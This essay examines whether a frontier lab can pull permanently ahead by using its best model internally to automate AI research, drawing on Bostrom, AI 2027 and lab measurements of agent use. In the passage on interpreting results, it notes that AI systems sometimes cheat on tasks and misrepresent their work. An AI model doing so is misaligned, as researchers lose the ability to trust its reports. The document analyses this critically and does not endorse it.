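# Does Keeping the Best AI Model In-House Let One Lab Pull Away From the Rest?

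## The argument and where it comes from

A frontier lab is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab usually runs a new model internally for some time before customers can use it, and its researchers can use that time to put the model to work on the next one. Some forecasters, AI safety researchers and lab executives expect this head start to compound. In their view, the best model speeds up its owner's research, faster research produces a better model sooner, and after enough rounds competitors can no longer catch up.

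The argument has five links:

1. AI models speed up the work of AI research.
2. Faster research work produces faster progress in AI.
3. The gain grows with the quality of the model, so each new model helps more than the one before.
4. Rivals lack an equally good model.
5. The resulting lead lasts long enough to decide the contest.

Anyone who accepts the conclusion has to accept all five.

### How a lab makes a better model

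A modern AI model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights using text, code and practice tasks. Inference means running the trained model, whether to answer a customer or to write code for the lab. Both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. A lab must divide its compute between large training runs, inference and the many smaller trials that test researchers' ideas. The compute used for these trials is called experimental compute.

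More compute and better algorithms both improve AI models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single score. AI research automation, meaning AI systems doing AI research and development that people did before, mainly affects algorithms, because a model can propose a training method, write the code and read the results, but adding compute still requires chips made in factories.

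Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a system available only to its developer. The paper comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The difference matters here because a lab can speed up its research with a model it also sells, but only exclusive use keeps the model from rivals.

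Recursive self-improvement (RSI) usually means AI capabilities feeding back into the making of more capable AI, but people apply the term to feedback of very different strengths. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has collected the competing definitions. For Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and others, any feedback from model capabilities to model improvement counts. Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, reserve it for growth that is fully autonomous. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loosest definition could fit almost any technology in history. OpenAI must have had something stronger in mind when it wrote in September 2026 of its "progress toward RSI", because on the loosest definition every lab whose staff write code with a chatbot already has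 RSI. The word "self" is also misleading. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it only to mean that the process refers back to itself, which doesn't require any model to rewrite its own code.

Because of this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that keeps speeding up even though outside inputs such as staff and training compute stay fixed. The term "intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous. Most writers use it for an AI-driven acceleration that produces years of progress in months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

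### Good, Bostrom and Hoffman

The idea goes back at least to Good (1965), whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines still, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion need not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the one before, or if a shortage of some other input holds up the cycle of improvement. Good was also comparing machines with people, not one laboratory with another, so his argument does not imply that the owner of the first such machine would pull away from the owner of the next.

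The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought rivals into it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) writes the growth of a system's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Early on, human developers supply the effort, but past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system, so optimization power rises with intelligence. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system does all the work and its optimization power equals its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly, because each generation is a better researcher than the last but the research is harder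 by the same factor. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, say as *k*/*I* with *k* constant, intelligence grows at a rate of *I*²/*k* and reaches infinity in a finite time. The assumption that machines do the research can therefore yield steady progress or an explosion, depending on how fast the problems get harder. The economists' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is a more careful version of that comparison.

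Bostrom thought a fast takeoff likely. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on his book, reconstructs his reasoning, supplying some assumptions that his chapter leaves unstated. In this reconstruction, as AI reaches human level, people put a lot of effort into improving it, while recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it, drops or holds steady. Within minutes to years, the system reaches the crossover, after which its own growing capacity drives the work. Recalcitrance does not rise much before superintelligence. A project that went through such a takeoff alone might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination.

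Members of the reading group doubted that a fast-growing project would become a dominant one. Growing interest in a project increases the effort behind it, but *Superintelligence 6* calls that very far from the project becoming large enough to rival the whole world in producing the inputs it needs. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, added that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If it became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousand-fold gain would leave it with a modest share of world output. Christiano accepted that a very fast change in capability could bring decisive advantage, especially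 if it took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional. The budget in his example is now dated, since AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) reported that Anthropic was planning to spend a billion dollars on a single model.

Ben Hoffman, a blogger, argued that a leader's advantage compounds only if private self-improvement is the fastest way to build a better system, not just a fast one. If a project could improve faster by selling its services and buying what others make, its progress would be tied to progress in the wider economy, and it would have no reason to leave the others behind.

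Hoffman used a simple economic model to argue that an AI project that did not trade with the outside market would fall behind one that did. A project needs hardware, which it can buy, and algorithms, which it can best design itself. Adding more of one while the other stays fixed helps less and less. In the simplest, symmetrical version of the model, the project improves fastest by spending half its effort earning money for hardware and half on its own algorithms. This even split is best at any fixed hardware price, and remains best if hardware gets steadily cheaper or the project's work earns steadily more.

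The outcome of competition then depends on who has access to the algorithms. If projects publish them or license them for a fee, anyone with the money can assemble an up-to-date system whenever doing so is profitable, and a single winner is unlikely. If each project keeps its algorithms secret, the leading one may at some point hold a substantial advantage over its nearest rival. Hoffman's version is more useful than Good's or Bostrom's for judging actual labs because it replaces a claim about the nature of intelligence with answerable questions about how much of what a lab needs it can buy and how much of what it discovers it can keep to itself.

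### AI 2027

The best-known recent version of the argument is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). It follows a company called OpenBrain, which builds its models above all to be good at AI research and whose competitors start out 3 to 9 months behind. By early 2026 in the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is 50 per cent faster than it would be without AI, which *AI 2027* calls a progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which *AI 2027* estimates account for about half of AI progress. Compute keeps growing at its ordinary pace, so when the multiplier later reaches 10, overall progress is only about five times faster.

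In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain has a model in January 2027, Agent-2, that triples the pace of its algorithmic work. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house, officially because releasing it would be dangerous, though the company wants to concentrate on internal research anyway. Later models raise the multiplier to 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September.

In July 2027, the trailing American companies release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. They are about six months behind, well within the range at the start of the story. The lead has hardly changed in calendar time, but OpenBrain now makes far more progress in six months than it did at the start, so its lead in capability has grown.

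Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February 2027, so the Chinese competitor, DeepCent, has the model that OpenBrain withheld, but it still progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace. AI 2027 attributes this mainly to compute, since China as a whole has 10 per cent of the world's supply and OpenBrain alone has 20. Much of OpenBrain's lead therefore comes from its chips rather than from keeping the model secret. By August DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25, and AI 2027 says the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink because of new American restrictions on chip exports.

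*AI 2027* was meant as a forecast, with hedges. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. But their median dates were somewhat later, and they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. In *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. A scenario of this kind can show that the links in the argument fit together and how large the multipliers would have to be, but finding out whether real multipliers are that large requires measurement.

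### The organisational version

Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in the same month, April 2025. Stix and colleagues start from a shortage of AI researchers, who are a frontier lab's scarcest and most valuable workers. A lab whose models could do their job might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. The lab could gain far more by using such a model than by selling access to it. Selling access would also give competitors the same tool, so the lab has a motive to hold the model back and stay quiet about what it can do. The leading labs would then be the most able to extend their lead. Apollo Research's summary of the report describes companies running this race while "sheltered from external oversight and competitors' eyes".

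Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their report has limited evidence that labs already behave this way. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Judging by its mission statement, Safe Superintelligence, which was founded to build superintelligence as its only product, will very likely keep every earlier system to itself. Six months of private use is a head start, but nobody has shown that it helped OpenAI extend its lead.

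The "winner takes all" claim is the weakest part of the argument. Stix and colleagues support it with a passage about sales from the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, whereas answering one query costs a few cents, and a company with costs like that can quickly capture a large market and leave the runner-up at a disadvantage. This reasoning favours a company that offers its model to as many customers as possible. It does not support the idea that a lab wins by keeping its model in-house to automate research. Stix and colleagues also suggest that the economic gain from reaching AGI first could be enormous and insurmountable, but they offer this as a possibility and do not derive it.

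### Three claims that run together

Much of the writing on this subject conflates the claims that one lab accelerates, that the gap between labs widens, and that one lab wins permanently.

A lab accelerates if it moves faster than it would have without AI. It can measure this without knowing anything about its competitors, and every lab can accelerate at once. Early in 2026, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, expected all the major American frontier labs to do so. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he described them automating their research at the same time, each going from a workforce in the thousands to an effective one in the hundreds of thousands. He left open whether this would mean faster progress of the familiar kind or a change in the strategic dynamics of the field.

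Showing that the gap between two labs is widening requires evidence about both of them. The follower must lack something the leader has, such as an equally good model or, as with DeepCent in *AI 2027*, the chips to run one. It also matters whether the gap is measured in months or in capability, because in that scenario the gap in months stays nearly constant while the gap in capability grows.

To win for good, a lab would also have to keep its lead. Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck for its 2023 funding round, which the news site TechCrunch obtained and AIwire also covered, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". But a gap can widen for a while and then close. *AI 2027* gives one reason in its explanation of the progress multiplier. If ordinary research would hit diminishing returns and physical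 limits after five to ten years, a lab working a hundred times faster would hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days. A slower lab could then catch up, because the leader would still be held at those limits.

Alexander answers that the contest may be over by then. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he considers a case in which America is on track to get superintelligence three months before China. He argues that whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to use it right away, and that whoever is on track to come second has a strong incentive to disrupt the race before that happens. On that view, a three-month lead could be enough, provided the leader can use superintelligence in that time to do something the follower cannot later undo.

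## How much research work the models already do inside the labs

The argument begins with the claim that AI models speed up AI research. Most of the evidence comes from the labs, because outsiders rarely see the work or its records. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) describes how the company's staff use Claude, its family of models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures on OpenAI's own researchers. Both companies sell the tools they report on, though both also list reasons to discount their numbers.

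Researchers mostly use the models as agents, programs in which a model runs commands, edits files, reads the results and tries again without a person typing each step. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of them. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds a full workday to the count.

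### The research cycle, stage by stage

OpenAI has measured how its agents' work divides among different kinds of AI research tasks. It sorted the agents' tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, into categories from a list of tasks by Epoch AI. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and grew further, while technical help and monitoring runs also grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total.

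Choosing the question is therefore still mostly human work. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. Anthropic thinks its staff still have an advantage in what researchers call taste, the judgement of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Models do contribute ideas. Google has said that it uses AI to come up with research ideas, to a degree that depends on the task. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which has 22 authors, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports Google's statement. It also cites work in which models predicted better than human experts, in some situations, which research ideas would succeed.

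Anthropic has tested judgement on a smaller scale, by asking models to propose the next step in an investigation. It used 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction on an open-ended problem, such as a crashing training run. Each model saw only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

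This evidence does not show that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had chosen badly. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If every decision were either poor or strong, a model that scored 64 per cent on the poor ones and 20 per cent on the strong ones would have the better idea most of the time only if more than two-thirds of researchers' decisions were poor. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent in five months is more informative than either score, since both models were tested on the same moments.

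Models can also design experiments, at least when someone gives them a fixed goal and a way to score results. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. The compute cost about $18,000, or a little over $22 per agent-hour. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys.

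Models have taken over coding more completely than any other stage of research. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code that nobody merges. The 80 per cent figure may be too low, because Anthropic cannot trace every line that Claude wrote and some of the remaining lines came from other software, not from people.

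The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Staff disagree about the quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026.

Anthropic says some of the extra code does work that would not have happened without Claude. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but that is not time saved if nobody would have done the work. Human review of all this code has become a bottleneck at the company, and a Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change first. Anthropic tested automated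 review on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

Once the code exists, agents are very good at repeatedly revising and running it to improve a fixed measure. Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speedup of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already spent years working on the lab's real training code, so it presumably leaves much less.

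OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter peaked in August 2026, in records going back to January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's compute also grew a good deal in that period, which allows more experiments with or without agents.

Models can greatly speed up debugging, but they still fail at some of it. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure one that caused the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect. OpenAI has seen fewer requests in one of the main channels where its researchers ask other teams for technical help.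 Attendance at several teams' office hours for struggling experimenters fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

The evidence is thinnest on how well models interpret results. They do well at reproducing finished research. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can replicate the findings. The success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. New research, however, has no published answer to check against. Chan and colleagues also note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so a researcher cannot simply accept an agent's account of what it found.

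Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops generally accept more preliminary work than the conferences that host them, and one accepted paper does not show how often an agent's conclusions would satisfy a specialist.

### How long a task an agent can handle

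OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research jobs "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. Over the preceding six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and could count only the tasks whose outcome it could establish.

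Benchmarks suggest that agents can now complete much longer tasks on their own. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. At a 50 per cent success rate, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

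The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures badly overstate what agents do in real research. In September 2026, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he used OpenAI's monthly data to argue that the horizon on real tasks at an 80 per cent success rate had stayed near 15 minutes. OpenAI published a longer series in November, and Google DeepMind has released a similar chart for a single period. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of four hours in early 2026. Estimates that extend the benchmark to newer models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

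Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the software might do the same task up to ten times faster. A task that counts as 160 minutes on the benchmark could then take an OpenAI researcher 16. That would explain a factor of ten in OpenAI's case, leaving a factor of about three. Naam attributes the rest to real work being messier than benchmark tasks, which a program must be able to score as right or wrong.

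His figures also have a weakness, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI reports that researchers are delegating increasingly complex work. If they delegate harder problems as agents improve, the success rate at a given task length can stay flat while the agents get better. An agent can also be useful without succeeding 80 per cent of the time. If it completes half of the day-long tasks it receives and a researcher can spot the failures in ten minutes, it still saves a lot of time.

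Anthropic's session data look more favourable. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counts a session as a success if another Claude judges that the first clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The company groups tasks by how open-ended they are, not by how long they would take a person, so nobody can derive a time horizon from the data. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

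This disagreement affects how soon we should expect agents to take over whole projects. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. If the tasks agents can reliably complete in everyday use are 15 minutes long, and that length is growing slowly, as Naam believes, that date is far too early.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the top three levels. At AL3 AI "collaborates" and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a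 high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would identify the problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, and led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Mint puts the share of AI-led work at under 1 per cent in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1 per cent in March, so on either account nearly all the growth happened in about half a year. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

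To "lead" a task under this definition, AI only has to be able to do most of it, and a person still writes the prompt and watches over the work. The word is easy to misread. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported the result for Bloomberg as the share of the work that Claude drives. Chan and colleagues describe it as the share that AI completed autonomously with only high-level supervision.

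The rating method could also inflate the index. Anthropic used its own models to rate internal records, including Slack messages. The models might overrate Claude's part in a task, and the records might describe what an agent did more fully than the thinking a researcher did before starting it. But these errors would have to have grown a great deal between March and August to produce the rise from 1 to 26 per cent, so the direction of change is more credible than the exact share.

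METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews, and METR published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remain in control of the research and use AI largely as an assistant, though it saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". This is consistent with an index in which most of the work is below AL4.

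Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

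### How much faster researchers say they work

Uplift is the factor by which AI use raises the output of a researcher or team, and a figure for it means little unless the reader knows which output was measured. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic believes the true uplift was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases.

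By October the self-reports were much higher. The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was double what employees had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae gives 12 as the top of the range, not the average. Taken literally, a twelvefold uplift means that a researcher does what used to be eight hours of work in 40 minutes.

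METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that respondents answered with little effort, and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. METR had criticised Anthropic's surveys before. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of staff about their use of the models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

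In the best-known piece of that research, a randomised trial from 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. Afterwards the developers thought AI had cut their working time by about 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with it. The slowdown is out of date, because the trial used models from early 2025, before agents could work alone for hours. But the developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped them, and better models do not necessarily make people better at judging their own speed.

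The developers thought they were working about 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but they were working about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size in March, their fourfold estimate would fall to about 2.7. That figure is only an illustration, since the error could be larger or smaller at a different company with different tools, but it suggests that the trial is a reason to lower the estimates rather than dismiss them. Anthropic's polls also had no control group, and someone who has used AI every day for a year can only guess how fast they would work without it. Cunningham and colleagues also rely on reported engineer uplift to estimate how strong the feedback loop is, so their estimate depends on the quality of such guesses too.

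### Lines, speed and shares of work

An eightfold rise in code, a fourfold rise in self-rated output and a 26 per cent share of AI-led work can all be true of the same company, because they measure different things. Lines of code measure volume. The count rises when an agent writes 300 lines to solve a problem that a person would have solved in 100, and when it clears a backlog that nobody thought worth an engineer's time. It falls when someone finds a simpler solution, which is often better research.

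People who rate their own uplift compare their output with what they imagine they would have produced in the same months without AI. In March, Anthropic asked respondents about projects they would have worked on anyway, so their answers exclude the extra tidying and tool-building that increase the number of lines of code. The answers also cover only each respondent's own work. A researcher may finish the code for an experiment in a tenth of the time but wait as long as before for a training run to end or for a colleague to approve the change.

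Claude's 26 per cent share of tasks could mean a modest or a very large gain in research speed, depending on further assumptions. Suppose the work Claude now leads used to take up 26 per cent of researchers' time and now takes none. If they spent the freed time on the rest of their work at the old pace, they would get through about 1.35 times as much of it (1 divided by 0.74). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising agents takes time. For comparison, a fourfold uplift on a fixed set of tasks would require researchers to spend three-quarters less time on them.

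None of these figures measures how fast a lab's models are improving, which requires comparing their capability at two dates. A lab could merge eight times as much code and hand a quarter of its tasks to agents without its models improving any faster, if the extra work mattered little to the next model. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of its research probably won't grow as fast as its amount of code and number of experiments. METR, unlike the polls, also measured the models themselves. In the same month that Anthropic's staff rated themselves around 12 times as productive, METR estimated that the company's models were gaining capability about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

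## Why faster research work need not mean faster progress

Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of the time in an AI research project, and agents make it ten times as fast. Coding then takes 4 per cent of the original time, everything else still takes 60 per cent, and the project runs 1/(0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would run only 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it holds for any process in which only one part speeds up.

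After the first tenfold gain, better coding agents add little. A second tenfold gain would raise the project's overall speed from 1.56 to 1.66 times its original level, while making the other work 20 per cent faster would raise it to 1.85 times. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

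Amdahl's law can underestimate the overall speedup because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same kind of project. If writing code takes almost no effort, they can choose projects that need a lot of code and little of anything else. How much this helps depends on whether code and ideas can substitute for the other things research needs, especially computing power.

### Compute for experiments

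A researcher whose agents can code ten ideas in an afternoon still needs chips to test them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own development without more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, which Epoch AI defines as training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. The other 10 per cent went to final training runs.

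Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI presumably thinks the agents are worth the compute.

Economists would ask whether research labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a lab with many more researchers can make do with the chips it has, for example by designing experiments more carefully and dropping weak ideas before testing them. If they are complements, extra researchers soon end up waiting for chips. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily a lab can replace one with the other. When compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a cost-minimising lab uses σ per cent more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it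 is below 1.

A standard formula shows how much depends on σ. With compute *C* and labour *L* weighted equally, and both set to 1 at the start,

research effort = [½ *C*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of *C* × *L*. The table gives the resulting research effort when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
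|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for actual labs. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that decade, so they could examine how strongly the labs shifted towards compute as its relative price fell.

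Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, in two ways. Their baseline version treats raw compute as the input to research. Labs bought far more compute per employee as it got cheaper, and σ comes out at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The alternative version instead uses the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even though compute became cheaper, and σ comes out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements. With a fixed stock of chips, a huge automated workforce could achieve a lot under the first estimate but nothing extra under the second.

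Whitfill and Wu do not choose between these results. The baseline uses better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, which instead fell to about zero.

The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each lab, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a bigger problem for the alternative version, where the number of large experiments is research compute divided by training compute. A constant ratio keeps the number of experiments constant, so the estimate depends entirely on how headcount changed. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that research compute was nine times training compute, though the two figures may count different things. Assuming the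 wrong constant ratio would not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate would be different if the true ratio changed over the decade.

More efficient algorithms would not necessarily relieve a shortage of experimental compute. They reduce the compute needed for a given experiment, but they also let the lab train a larger effective model with the same chips, so an experiment close to the frontier still uses the same fraction of the lab's compute. Learning more from small experiments would help. If results at a thousandth of full size reliably predict results at full size, a lab can run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. Researchers already extrapolate from small models, and Chan and colleagues think that more research could improve the method, although small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. AI would therefore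 ease the shortage most if it became better than people at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones.

The labs could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their results. An easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

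### Data

Researchers usually count any improvement that does not come from more compute as "algorithmic progress". That includes better training data, so Anson Ho calls the term a bit of a misnomer in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026). If better data accounts for most of the improvement, agents that write excellent code may speed up only a small part of this progress.

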